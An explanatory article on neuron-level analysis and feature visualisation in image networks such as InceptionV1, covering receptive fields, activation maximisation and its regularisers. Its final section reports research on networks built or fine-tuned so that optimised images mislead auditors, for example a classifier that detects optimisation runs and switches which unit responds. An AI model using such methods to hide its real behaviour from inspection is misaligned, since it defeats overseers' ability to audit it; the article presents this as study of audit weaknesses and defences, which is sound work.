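# Neuron-level analysis and feature visualisation in small image networks

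## Image networks, their units, and what it means to explain a unit

Neuron-level analysis is a branch of interpretability research, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers examine a network's internal units, or neurons, and try to find out what in an image makes each unit respond and how that response affects the network's output. One of their main tools is feature visualisation, in which a computer adjusts an image step by step until a chosen unit responds strongly to it. They usually study convolutional neural networks, the dominant design for image recognition in the 2010s. The most closely studied of these is InceptionV1, which a team at Google built in 2014 to sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

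### From pixels to class scores

A network receives an image as one or more grids of numbers, called channels, with one number per pixel in each. A greyscale image has one channel, for brightness, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer uses filters to turn the channels it receives into a new set of channels.

A filter is a small array of learned numbers called weights. The layer places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath, adds up the products, and adds one more learned number, the bias. It then applies a fixed function to the sum, usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The layer repeats this calculation at every position with the same weights.

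In a greyscale image where 0 is black and 1 is white, a 3×3 filter whose rows are all (-1, 0, 1), with a bias of 0, detects vertical edges with the bright side on the right. On a patch whose columns are 0, 0 and 1, dark except for its right edge, each row contributes (-1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, so the three rows sum to 3. On a uniform patch, the negative and positive terms cancel, so the sum is 0 at any brightness. On the reversed patch, with columns 1, 0 and 0, the sum is -3, which the ReLU changes to 0. The filter also responds less strongly to some other patterns, such as a diagonal edge with rows (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1), which gives 2. A bias of -2 would make the detector more selective by reducing the 3 to 1 and the 2 to 0.

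On an image six pixels wide, black in its left half and white in its right, this filter fits into four positions along each row and gives 0, 3, 3, 0. The full grid of such results is one new channel. A layer has many filters and so produces many channels, and each filter in the next layer takes input from all of them. Between some layers the network also pools, replacing each small block of a channel with the block's largest value or its average. Taking the larger value of each pair turns 0, 3, 3, 0 into 3, 3, which still shows that there is an edge but no longer shows exactly where it is.

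After the last convolutional layer, InceptionV1 averages each channel over all positions. Its final layer then computes, for every class, a weighted sum of those averages plus a bias. This score is the class's logit. A function called softmax converts the logits z into probabilities:

p(class i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Only differences between logits matter here. A class whose logit is 2 higher than another's gets about 7.4 times its probability.

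Training sets the network's weights by starting from random values and adjusting them in small steps to reduce the network's errors on labelled photographs. Because nobody chooses the weights, an engineer can inspect every number in the finished network and repeat every calculation without knowing what any of the intermediate numbers stand for.

### How much of the image a unit can respond to

The receptive field is the part of the input image that can affect a unit's activation at one position. In the first layer it is simply the area under the filter. It grows with depth, because a filter in a later layer covers several positions of the layer before it, each of which already draws on a patch of the image. For a single chain of layers, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width as

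r = 1 + Σ_l (k_l − 1) · s_1 · s_2 · … · s_(l−1)

where k_l is the width of the filter or pooling block in layer l, and s is a layer's stride, the number of positions the filter moves between one calculation and the next. Two 3×3 layers with stride 1 give a receptive field 5 pixels wide. If the first of them moves two pixels at a time, the width becomes 1 + 2 + (2 × 2) = 7. Where a network has parallel branches with aligned centres, the widest branch sets the figure.

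The formula gives the outer limit of the receptive field. Pixels near the centre reach the unit by more paths than pixels at the edge, so they have more influence on it. Araujo and colleagues cite measurements in which this influence falls off from the centre roughly along a bell curve.

### Why the first layer can be viewed as pictures

A first-layer unit in InceptionV1 has a 7×7 filter over three colour channels. Its 147 weights can be printed as a colour tile seven pixels wide. The tile shows the pattern that excites the unit most, because among all patches whose squared pixel values add up to the same total, the patch proportional to the filter produces the largest weighted sum. In most image networks, these tiles show striped patches at various angles, known as Gabor filters, and contrasts between two colours.

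This works poorly for deeper filters. A typical unit a few layers into InceptionV1 combines 256 channels over a 5×5 area, which comes to 6,400 weights, and a colour image can show only three channels. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard factorisation method to compress the input channels of deep filters to three. The resulting pictures show tidy spatial structure, but Voss and colleagues concede that they reveal little about what the weights do in the network. The larger obstacle is that a weight can't be interpreted without knowing what its input represents. A large positive weight on channel 37 means that the unit responds more when channel 37 is active, which explains nothing until we know what channel 37 responds to. First-layer weights are "contextualized automatically", as Olah puts it in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (slides for a 2020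 talk), because their inputs are red, green and blue. For every other layer, researchers have to supply the context themselves, using optimised images, searches through labelled photographs and other methods of unit-level analysis.

### Units, directions and features

A unit, or neuron, is one channel of a convolutional layer, a learned detector that the layer applies at every position. Its activation is the number it outputs for a given image, either at one position or summarised across all positions, for instance by taking the maximum. Some published neuron counts instead count each position of each channel separately. This is why AlexNet, the network that made convolutional designs famous in 2012, is usually described as having 650,000 neurons, although its five convolutional layers have fewer than 1,400 channels in total.

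A direction is a weighted combination of the units in one layer. If the units have activations a_1 to a_n at some position, the direction with weights w_1 to w_n has the value w_1·a_1 + … + w_n·a_n. A single unit is a direction with one weight equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0.

The more general notion matters because a network's arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a property of the image lines up with one unit. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that set much of the field's vocabulary, claims that networks consist of features, that features correspond to directions, and that researchers can often, though not always, study features as individual units. It calls a feature meaningful if it really responds to a property that can be put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. The essay presents the claim as speculative and acknowledges that many researchers doubt it.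 It also reports an exception, a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Such a unit is called polysemantic. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer holds more features than it has units by letting their directions overlap.

### InceptionV1, and what counts as small

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, takes colour images 224 pixels square. It has three ordinary convolutional layers followed by nine blocks, named mixed3a to mixed5b. Each block runs several branches on the same input: a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3, a 5×5, and a pooling step. It then stacks their output channels into one list. A narrow 1×1 layer, called the bottleneck, comes before the 3×3 and 5×5 filters and reduces the number of input channels, so the larger filters need less computation. The network is 22 layers deep, counting two layers of weights per block and one final layer for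 the logits.

The table gives the number of units in the published design. The receptive fields follow from the formula above.

| Layer | Units | Receptive field (pixels across) |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 7 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 11 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 19 |
| mixed3a | 256 | 59 |
| mixed3b | 480 | 91 |
| mixed4a | 512 | 171 |
| mixed4b | 512 | 235 |
| mixed4c | 512 | 299 |
| mixed4d | 528 | 363 |
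| mixed4e | 832 | 427 |
| mixed5a | 832 | 587 |
| mixed5b | 1,024 | 715 |

From mixed4b onward the receptive field is wider than the image, so any part of the image could affect a unit's response. The listed units add up to about 5,800. Olah gives a round figure of roughly 10,000 for the whole network, which presumably includes the bottlenecks and outputs. He estimates that he and his colleagues at OpenAI understood about 3,000 of these quite well, with coverage of around 80% in the early layers. This is the group's judgement of its own work, and the slides give no threshold for "quite well".

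The survey *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018) lists 7 million weights for InceptionV1 and 60 million for AlexNet. One of the early digit readers that Yann LeCun's group built at Bell Labs, now known as LeNet-1, had 2,578. Its first layer had four 5×5 filters and four biases, 104 numbers in all. The largest language models whose developers disclose a size have a trillion weights or more, over 100,000 times as many as InceptionV1. Measured in ratios, InceptionV1 is closer to the digit reader than to those models, and in that sense it is small. It is still large for a person studying it by hand. At one hour per unit, 10,000 units would take a full-time researcher about five years.

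### Three questions about a unit

An explanation of a unit may describe what in an image activates it, how earlier units produce its activation, or how its activation affects the network's output. Researchers use the word "understand" for all three, but explaining one may not explain the others.

Even working out what excites a unit can be difficult. Olah shows that the photographs that most strongly activate one unit in mixed4b are all of dogs' heads. These photographs are equally consistent with a dog head detector, a snout detector with a wide receptive field, or a detector for a kind of fur that grows only on heads. An optimised image contains snout, eyes and fur in a rough head-like arrangement, and Olah takes this as support for the first reading.

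How earlier units produce the response depends on the weights, which responses alone may not reveal. For example, suppose one filter has rows (-1, 0, 1) and another has rows (0, -1, 1). After the ReLU, both give 3 on a patch with columns 0, 0, 1, and both give 0 on a uniform patch and on the reversed patch (columns 1, 0, 0). An experimenter who tried only those patches would conclude that the two units are the same, but on a patch with columns 0, 1, 1, the first gives 3 and the second gives 0.

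Weights have the advantage of applying to every image. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes them as the most natural components for a context-independent account of a network, though it adds that polysemantic units make them hard to read directly. But weights alone do not show what excites a unit in practice. With a bias of -4, the edge filter would never respond, because pixel values between 0 and 1 cannot push its sum above 3. This is easy to spot in the first layer. In deeper layers, whether a unit responds depends on which combinations of earlier activations real photographs produce, so a researcher has to run photographs through the network to find out.

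Researchers can test how a unit affects the output by intervening on it, for example by removing it. Olah reports that removing a unit for right-facing heads and necks caused InceptionV1 to misclassify animals that face right. This is good evidence that the network relies on the unit for those animals, but weaker evidence about what the unit detects, because removing a detector for the outline of a neck, or for fur lying in one direction, might produce the same errors. Knowing what a unit detects also does not establish that it affects the output. A unit can respond only to vertical edges, through weights that are easy to interpret, and still contribute nothing to any logit, either because later layers give it weights near zero or because other units carry the same information.

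Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that certain mixed3b units are curve detectors. Four concern what excites the units: optimised images, photographs, artificially drawn curves, and photographs rotated until one detector stops responding and the detector for the next orientation starts. Two concern the computation. Olah and colleagues identified a curve-detecting procedure in the weights, then set new weights by hand to follow the same procedure and obtained units that behave much like the originals. The last argument concerns how the network uses the detectors. Units in later layers that respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces take input from them as one would expect, but the argument traces their influence only to these units, well before the logits.

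## Images optimised to excite a unit

Feature visualisation reverses the roles in training: the weights stay fixed while the image changes. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wrote this as an optimisation problem and named it activation maximisation:

x* = argmax f(x), over all images x with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values, f(x) is the unit's activation, and x* is the image that makes f(x) largest. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Fixing it at a constant ρ gives the search an end point, because many units respond more and more as the contrast of the same pattern increases. Later researchers mostly replaced the fixed norm with a penalty, and many also change the image slightly at random before each measurement. With both devices the problem becomes:

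x* = argmax E_τ[f(τ(x))] − λ·R(x)

E_τ is an average over the random changes τ, R(x) is a penalty on images that look unnatural, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

The first step is to choose f. The table gives the common options, most of them from *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017).

| Objective | Quantity to maximise | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| One position | One unit's activation at one place | A single copy of the pattern |
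| Channel | One unit's activations added over all positions | The pattern repeated across the image |
| Direction | A weighted sum of several units' activations | A pattern for the combination |
| Layer | The sum of all squared activations in a layer | An exaggeration of whatever the layer already responds to |
| Logit | One class's score before softmax | Parts and textures of the class |

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) optimised images for a class's score before softmax and for its probability after softmax, and got worse pictures from the probability. One possible reason is that an image can raise the probability by lowering the scores of rival classes, without containing any more of the class itself. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also got worse pictures from the probability, but they suggest another possible reason, that softmax makes the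 optimisation harder.

The next step is to fill an image with random noise and compute the gradient, which gives for every pixel the rate at which f would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation, the calculation that training uses for weights, supplies all of these rates in one backward pass. The program then moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises f,

x ← x + η·∇f(x)

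where η is the step size, and repeats. Erhan and colleagues took f to be the unit's weighted sum plus bias, before the final fixed function. In a network with ReLUs this choice has a practical benefit. If the starting noise gives a negative sum, the ReLU outputs 0 and goes on outputting 0 after any small change, so its gradient is 0 and the ascent never starts.

### Two units with a known answer

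Take one row of the edge filter from the previous section, w = (-1, 0, 1), as a unit that computes w·x = -x_1 + x_3. If we treat the two lists as arrows with an angle θ between them, then

w·x = ‖w‖ · ‖x‖ · cos θ

With ‖x‖ fixed, only the angle θ can vary, and the result is largest when θ = 0. The best image is therefore a positive multiple of w, which is why a first-layer filter can be viewed as a picture.

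Gradient ascent finds this image easily. The gradient of w·x is w at every point, so each step adds a multiple of w. With a step size of 1 and the image rescaled to length 1 after each step, the starting noise (0.2, 0.6, 0.3) becomes (-0.49, 0.37, 0.79), then (-0.63, 0.16, 0.76), then (-0.68, 0.06, 0.73), and approaches (-0.71, 0, 0.71). Negative values are pixels darker than average. The middle pixel has no effect on the unit, and the rescaling gradually removes its noise. Replacing the fixed norm with a penalty of λ‖x‖² gives the same pattern. The gradient becomes w − 2λx, which is zero at x = w/(2λ), so λ affects only the contrast.

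Another unit computes max(a·x, b·x), where a = (-1, 0, 1) is the same edge and b = (-1, 2, -1) is a thin bright line. Among images of length 1, the largest possible a·x is √2, about 1.41, and the largest possible b·x is √6, about 2.45. The gradient is a wherever a·x is larger and b wherever b·x is larger. At the starting image (0.2, 0.6, 0.3), a·x is 0.1 and b·x is 0.7, so the ascent follows b and ends at the line. Swapping the last two pixels changes these values to 0.4 and -0.2, and the ascent ends at the edge. The ascent never switches patterns, because a·b = 0 and adding either pattern to the image leaves the other's dot product unchanged. Which pattern it reaches depends only on whether the third pixel of the starting noise is brighter than the second, so half of all random starts lead to each.

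A researcher who runs the ascent only once will see either an edge or a line, and will not learn that the unit also responds to the other. Erhan and colleagues suggest three ways to report what was found when different starts give different results: average them, keep the strongest, or display them all. Averaging would blend the edge with the line, keeping the strongest would always show the line, and displaying them all would show both patterns.

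A small change to the unit gives a different kind of misleading image. If the unit applies a ReLU to a·x and to b·x and adds the results, the best image is (-0.71, 0.71, 0), which gives 2.83, more than either pattern gives alone. This image is a compromise between the edge and the line and doesn't clearly show either.

Erhan and colleagues tested units in two kinds of network that learn without labels, trained on handwritten digits 28 pixels square and on patches of natural images 12 pixels square. For each unit, they ran the optimisation from nine random starting images and kept the result that excited the unit most. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, and each pattern mostly excited its own unit rather than the others. But when they enlarged the natural patches to 20 pixels square, the results from different starts no longer agreed. They suspected that the method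 had worked only because the smaller images were so simple.

### From small patches to InceptionV1

Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, which they believed nobody had done before. They maximised a class's logit minus λ‖x‖², starting from an image of zeros. The network had been trained on photographs with the average photograph subtracted, so they added that average back at the end. Their images often show several aspects of a class at once. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new penalties to get clearer images for units at every layer.

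*Inceptionism*, a Google blog post (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), brought the technique to the public in June 2015. Two weeks later the same engineers released code under the name DeepDream. DeepDream usually starts from a photograph and maximises the sum of a layer's squared activations. If a unit's activation is a, the gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so the units that already respond most have the most influence on the next change to the image. A cloud that weakly excites a bird detector becomes a little more like a bird, which excites the detector further. The resulting pictures are striking but give little information about any particular unit.

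In 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published pictures for every channel of InceptionV1 and the method that became standard. Much of their article is about a problem that the squared-norm penalty doesn't solve.

### Noise, and how to suppress it

Plain gradient ascent on a unit in a network such as InceptionV1 yields an image full of fine, high-contrast noise that strongly excites the unit. If the ascent runs long enough, some of the expected pattern also appears, but the noise dominates. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert relate this noise to adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations that cause a network to misclassify them.

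"Feature Visualization" (Olah et al., 2017) traces part of the high-frequency noise in these images to layers that skip positions, though it doesn't claim to explain the noise fully. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each lie under two filter positions, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 lie under only one. The gradient therefore tends to alternate between larger and smaller values, and repeated steps build up a checkerboard. Max pooling adds to the effect by passing the gradient back only to the largest value in each block. The objective f doesn't counter this because it measures only the unit's response, not whether the image could be a photograph.

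**Frequency penalties** act on the noise directly. The frequency of a pattern is how rapidly it alternates across the image, so a smooth sky has low frequencies and a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard has the highest. One common penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 scores 1 and the row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 scores 5, although both have the same number of bright pixels. Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. Both methods also weaken real edges and fine textures, which may be what the unit detects. A bilateral filter, which blurs the image but preserves sharp edges, reduces this damage.

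**Random transformations** require the image to excite the unit even after it has been slightly moved, resized or rotated. A checkerboard that lines up with a layer's stride no longer does so when the image moves by one pixel, whereas an eye 40 pixels wide hardly changes. In the 2017 recipe, the program shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. It chooses new random values at each of 2,560 steps.

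**Fourier parameterisation** uses a Fourier transform to write the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the program adjusts the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels. It also scales the waves to match natural images, in which low frequencies are much stronger than high ones. Suppose a wave's strength is s·z, where s is fixed in advance and the program adjusts z. If g is the gradient with respect to the strength and η is the step size, a plain ascent step changes z by η·s·g and so changes the strength by η·s²·g. For the same gradient, a high-frequency wave with s = 0.1 therefore grows 100 times more slowly than a wave with s = 1. The 2017 recipe separates the colour channels in a similar way, because red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together.

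Unlike a penalty, this scaling doesn't change which image is optimal, only the path the ascent takes towards it. High frequencies can still develop if the gradient favours them for long enough. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert couldn't tell whether the scaling only speeds up the ascent or also leads it to a different local optimum. Their runs kept improving as they added steps, which suggests that the runs never converged.

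Learned priors restrict the search to realistic images. In one version, the program optimises the input to an image generator, a separate network trained to produce natural-looking pictures. This gives the most photographic results but makes it hard to tell which details come from the unit and which from the generator. If a picture for a beak detector includes a whole bird, the generator may have added the rest of the bird because beaks rarely appear without one.

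### Several pictures for one unit

None of these remedies deals with the max(a·x, b·x) problem, in which a clean and natural-looking picture still shows only one of two patterns. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore optimise several images together and reward them for being different. For each image they compute a table G, called a Gram matrix, whose entry for channels i and j is

G_ij = Σ over positions of a_i · a_j

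Each image has a table with an entry for every pair of channels, and the entry is large when the two channels are active in the same places. The diversity term added to the objective is minus the sum of the cosine similarities between the tables of every pair of images. Two images with the same mixture of textures have similar tables, which lowers the objective.

Optimising a diverse set of images changed the interpretation of unit 143 in mixed4a. A single optimised image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Some images in the diverse set had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur seemed the better description. Photographs broadly supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled fur. For unit 55 in mixed4e, the method produced images of cats, foxes and cars, which is evidence that the unit is polysemantic.

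Because it pushes the images to differ, the diversity term can add unrelated details, such as stray eyes, and can divide a feature in unnatural ways. For a unit that responds to many kinds of ball, the optimised images mixed the kinds together instead of showing a football in one and a tennis ball in another.

### Methods for deeper networks

The 2017 recipe works well on InceptionV1 but poorly on many newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) investigated why in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They used the recipe to make pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet classes from a vision transformer, a more recent design without convolutional layers. On average, the pictures had far more energy in high frequencies than real photographs do. They saw no such excess in older networks such as LeNet and VGG.

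Their method, MACO, removes the excess by fixing how much of each frequency the image contains. Each wave in a Fourier transform has a magnitude r, its strength, and a phase φ, which determines where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet photographs and optimises only the phases:

φ* = argmax E_τ[f(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ))))]

where F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. This halves the number of quantities to adjust and needs no penalty term. Only two random transformations remain, added noise and cropping. Fel and colleagues chose to free the phases because experiments on human vision indicate that people recognise objects mainly by phase.

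MACO was compared with the 2017 recipe on 500 class pictures from each of three modern networks. MACO's pictures were closer to real photographs of the same class, and other networks recognised them more often. For pictures made from a ResNet, the older VGG16 network classified 90% of MACO's correctly, against 20% of the 2017 recipe's. The pictures also helped people predict the networks' class scores in an experiment with 174 participants. All of these measurements concern class logits, so they don't show that MACO improves pictures of units in the middle of a network.

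Fel and colleagues also found that the more natural pictures were not the strongest stimuli. When they removed the cropping and then the noise from MACO, the average logit rose from about 5 to 8 and then to 12, while the pictures moved further from real photographs. MACO's fixed set of magnitudes can also rule out a unit's best image. If a unit responds to fine stripes that fill the frame, its best image needs far more energy at one high frequency than an average photograph has, and MACO can't supply it. The researchers concede that a faithful picture may have to depart from natural frequencies, for instance to expose a spurious feature.

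Fixing the Fourier magnitudes, as MACO does, may not help on InceptionV1. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method that changes a real photograph to excite a unit more. In tests on InceptionV1, MACO with the magnitudes fixed to those of the starting photograph gave slightly noisier and lower-contrast results than the ordinary Fourier parameterisation. This result may not carry over to images optimised from noise.

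In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) search for an image that produces activations in the network's earlier layers similar to those produced by reference photographs, instead of maximising an activation. They use random photographs of a class as references when visualising that class, and the image patches that most excite an inner unit when visualising that unit.

VITAL compares activations without regard to where in the image they occur. Suppose a channel gives 0, 0, 1 and 5 at the four positions of a reference photograph, and 2, 0, 3 and 1 on the current image. VITAL ranks both lists and uses the reference values as targets for the current values of the same rank. The largest current value, 3, gets a target of 5, the next largest, 2, gets a target of 1, and the other two get 0. The program then changes the image to reduce the squared differences between values and targets. Matching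 the values this way discourages repetition, because an image with ten copies of an eye has too many high activations in the eye channel. Ignoring position may also be why Görgün and colleagues report trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

The image patches that most excite an inner unit often share irrelevant content, such as grass behind the animals that excite an ear detector. To keep such content out of the generated image, VITAL multiplies each activation by a relevance score, an estimate of how much that activation contributed to the target unit. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, and any errors in them can carry over into the image.

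Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL on five modern networks. They used CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, to classify each picture. With a ResNet50, CLIP correctly classified 67% of VITAL's pictures and 13% of MACO's, compared with 69% of real photographs. In a separate test, 58 participants rated VITAL's pictures higher and described them more accurately.

The pictures in these results look like their classes, but the method almost guarantees this. In the basic version for classes, the quantity that the program minimises doesn't include the class's logit. The program matches the activations that photographs of goldfish produce, so a recognisable goldfish is good evidence that the earlier layers preserve what goldfish look like, but weaker evidence about which parts of a goldfish raise the logit. Ordinary optimisation, by contrast, can separate what excites a unit from what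 merely appears alongside it in photographs, but its pictures are harder to recognise.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, question the search for a single best image because the most probable point of a distribution can be quite unlike a typical sample from it. For example, if each pixel of a 224 × 224 greyscale image is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the most probable image is uniform grey, with a norm of 0, but almost every sample is speckled noise with a norm close to 224. An optimised image may be just as untypical of the images that excite a unit.

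They replace it with a set of samples. Let p(x) be the distribution of natural images. Among all distributions whose average activation reaches a chosen level, they want the one that departs least from p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution differs from another. The solution is

q(x) = p(x) · exp(β·f(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and β rises with the chosen level. Applied to the unit that computes max(a·x, b·x), the formula recovers both patterns. Suppose that the only natural images are the edge and the line at length 1, and that they are equally common. With β = 1, the line is e^(2.45 − 1.41), or about 2.8, times as likely as the edge, so roughly a quarter of the samples show the edge. With β = 5 the ratio is close to 180, and the samples are about as one-sided as a single optimised image.

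Nobody has an exact formula for p, so Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into an image over many small steps. At each step they also adjust the image to increase the activation. They tested this on a large network from the DINOv3 family, which is much newer than InceptionV1. They targeted directions rather than single units. These directions were learned by a variant of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set.

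For 100 of these directions, Zhou and colleagues compared the samples with MACO's pictures at similar levels of activation. Four people rated how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared idea, on a scale from 1 to 4. The samples averaged 2.92 and MACO's pictures 1.92. The panel was small, and the raters did not judge whether the idea was the right one. The method also brings back the problem of learned priors. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image generator may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. The method is also slower than ordinary optimisation and needs more memory.

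### What a single optimised image establishes

An optimised image proves that at least one image strongly excites the unit. Anyone can check this by passing the image through the network and reading off the activation. The image can also rule out some explanations of what the unit detects. If an image of fur with no eyes or outline strongly excites a supposed dog head detector, the unit can respond strongly without a head in the image.

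The image gives much less information about how the unit behaves on ordinary photographs, most of which excite it far less or not at all. Suppose the unit that computes max(a·x, b·x) belongs to a network that processes street scenes, which contain many edges and few thin bright lines. Nearly all of its activity would then come from edges, although its strongest optimised image is a line. The image would correctly show what excites the unit most, but would mislead readers about what it usually detects. This mismatch arises without anyone designing it, and researchers have produced much larger mismatches by deliberately building networks with misleading images.

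## Proofs and constructions that test whether optimised images mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked how far a unit's optimised image can depart from its behaviour on photographs. They call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's optimised image without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test images. They built networks in which the two are unrelated, looked for a milder form of this problem in an unaltered InceptionV1, and proved limits on what anyone can infer from a unit's maximum.

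### A switch between photographs and optimised images

Gradient ascent starts from noise and ends at an image that still doesn't look like a photograph, so a classifier can tell the two kinds of input apart at every step. Geirhos and colleagues turned this into a switch. They took two class units from InceptionV1, F for feathers and D for doughnuts, and added a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from an optimisation run. Three further units combine them:

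B = max(0, D − k·E)

C = max(0, F + k·E − k)

A = B + C

Here k is a constant at least as large as any activation of D or F. Let k be 100, and suppose a photograph of a feather gives F = 12, D = 1 and E = 1. Then B = max(0, 1 − 100) = 0 and C = max(0, 12 + 100 − 100) = 12, so A is 12, the same as F. Now suppose the starting noise gives F = 2, D = 1 and E = 0. Then B = 1 and C = max(0, 2 − 100) = 0, so A is 1, the same as D. C's gradient is also 0, so the ascent follows D alone. The resulting picture for A is a doughnut, although A responds to feathers in photographs. The accompanying proof shows that the switch is exact whenever E is correct.

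E was a network with six convolutional layers, trained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs and 472,500 images from different stages of optimisation runs. It classified 99.49% of held-out images correctly. Geirhos and colleagues then gave every class unit in the final layer its own switch, so that optimising an image for one class produced the image for the class 100 places away in the list. The network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, a loss they attribute to E's occasional errors. The altered and original networks made the same prediction on 98.6% of photographs of things outside the ImageNet classes. Turning off the random transformations in the standard recipe changed the optimised images substantially, but E still detected them just as accurately.

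The false picture doesn't have to come from an existing unit. In another version, D is a filter as large as the whole image, with the *Mona Lisa* as its weights. The ascent recovers the weights, as it does for any linear filter, and produces a somewhat distorted *Mona Lisa*.

Another construction needs no classifier, because optimised images usually excite a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added an extra term to each of the 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50, with a bias so negative that the term stayed at 0 for photographs. The ascent raised the original activation until the extra term switched on, after which that term dominated. The optimised images for all 512 units were nearly the same, and the network's accuracy didn't change. Starting the ascent from a photograph instead of noise gave the same result.

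### Changing the picture by fine-tuning

Both constructions add parts to the network, which an auditor with the weights could notice, especially in a standard architecture such as InceptionV1. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* by retraining the weights without changing the architecture.

The attacker picks a target image s and trains the unit to have the gradient

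∇f(x) = γ·(s − x)

for images x near the noise from which the ascent usually starts. This gradient points straight at the target. If the ascent has step size η and the attacker sets γ = 1/η, a single step gives x + η·(1/η)·(s − x) = s. Since the attacker may not know the exact step size, the training also shapes the gradient around the target, so that an ascent that over- or undershoots still settles there. A second term in the training objective penalises changes to the activations that real photographs produce. The two goals conflict less than one might expect, because photographs look nothing like the starting noise. The attacker does have to know roughly where the ascent starts, but the common software packages all start from similar noise.

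In a small digit network, the attack changed the picture for the "0" unit into a cross and lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 99.0%. In a ResNet-50, it made the picture for the wolf spider unit resemble a Dalmatian and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. That unit still separated wolf spiders from other photographs almost perfectly. The resemblance was only partial, with similarity rising from 0.53 to 0.69 on a measure that gives 1 for identical images.

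Small networks were harder to manipulate without reducing their accuracy. Bareeva and colleagues attacked 16 networks of different depths and widths, all trained on 32-by-32-pixel photographs, to make the optimised image for the "cat" unit look like a goldfish. The narrowest networks lost between 30 and 51 points of accuracy, and the widest lost between 2 and 5. Bareeva and colleagues suggest that a network needs spare capacity to memorise the target image.

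The proposed defence is to look at the photographs that activate the unit most. For the wolf spider unit, about 72 of the top 100 photographs were the same before and after the attack. A Dalmatian ranked first after the attack, but it was the only one in the list. An auditor doesn't need the original network for this check, because an optimised image of a Dalmatian is suspicious when most of the top photographs show spiders. The check does require suitable photographs. In some of the other networks, the attack changed the top few photographs considerably, and the original concept reappeared only in a broader sample of strongly activating ones.

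An attacker can also change which photographs excite a unit most. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023) describes a fine-tuning method that does this while keeping the network's predictions close to the original. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) targets photographs and optimised images together, for every channel in a layer, by raising the lowest activations in a small region around a target image. When Bareeva and colleagues tried this joint attack on the wolf spider unit, accuracy fell from 76% to 69% or lower and the pictures came no closer to the target. This is weak evidence that faking both is difficult, because they tested one unit and were comparing a rival method with their own.

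### Optimised images inside an unaltered network

The published InceptionV1 has no deliberately built switch between optimised images and photographs, but training might still have led it to process them differently. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations from both kinds of image in each layer. They used images optimised for class units because it is known which photographs those units should respond to. If an image optimised for a cat class shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same earlier units as photographs of cats do.

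They measured similarity by rank correlation, which is 1 when two images put a layer's activations in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. They then rescaled it:

score = (s_opt − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_same is the average similarity between two photographs of the same class, s_diff is the average between photographs of different classes, and s_opt is the average between a class's photographs and its optimised images. If these are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.21 in a layer, the score is 0.1. A full comparison would have taken centuries of computing time, so they sampled ten classes at random and made ten optimised images for each.

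The score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. In those earlier layers, photographs of a class resembled the optimised images of that class about as little as they resembled photographs of unrelated classes. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues accept that optimised images might differ from photographs in edges and textures, but the low scores extended into layers that earlier work describes as detecting object parts. They conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images.

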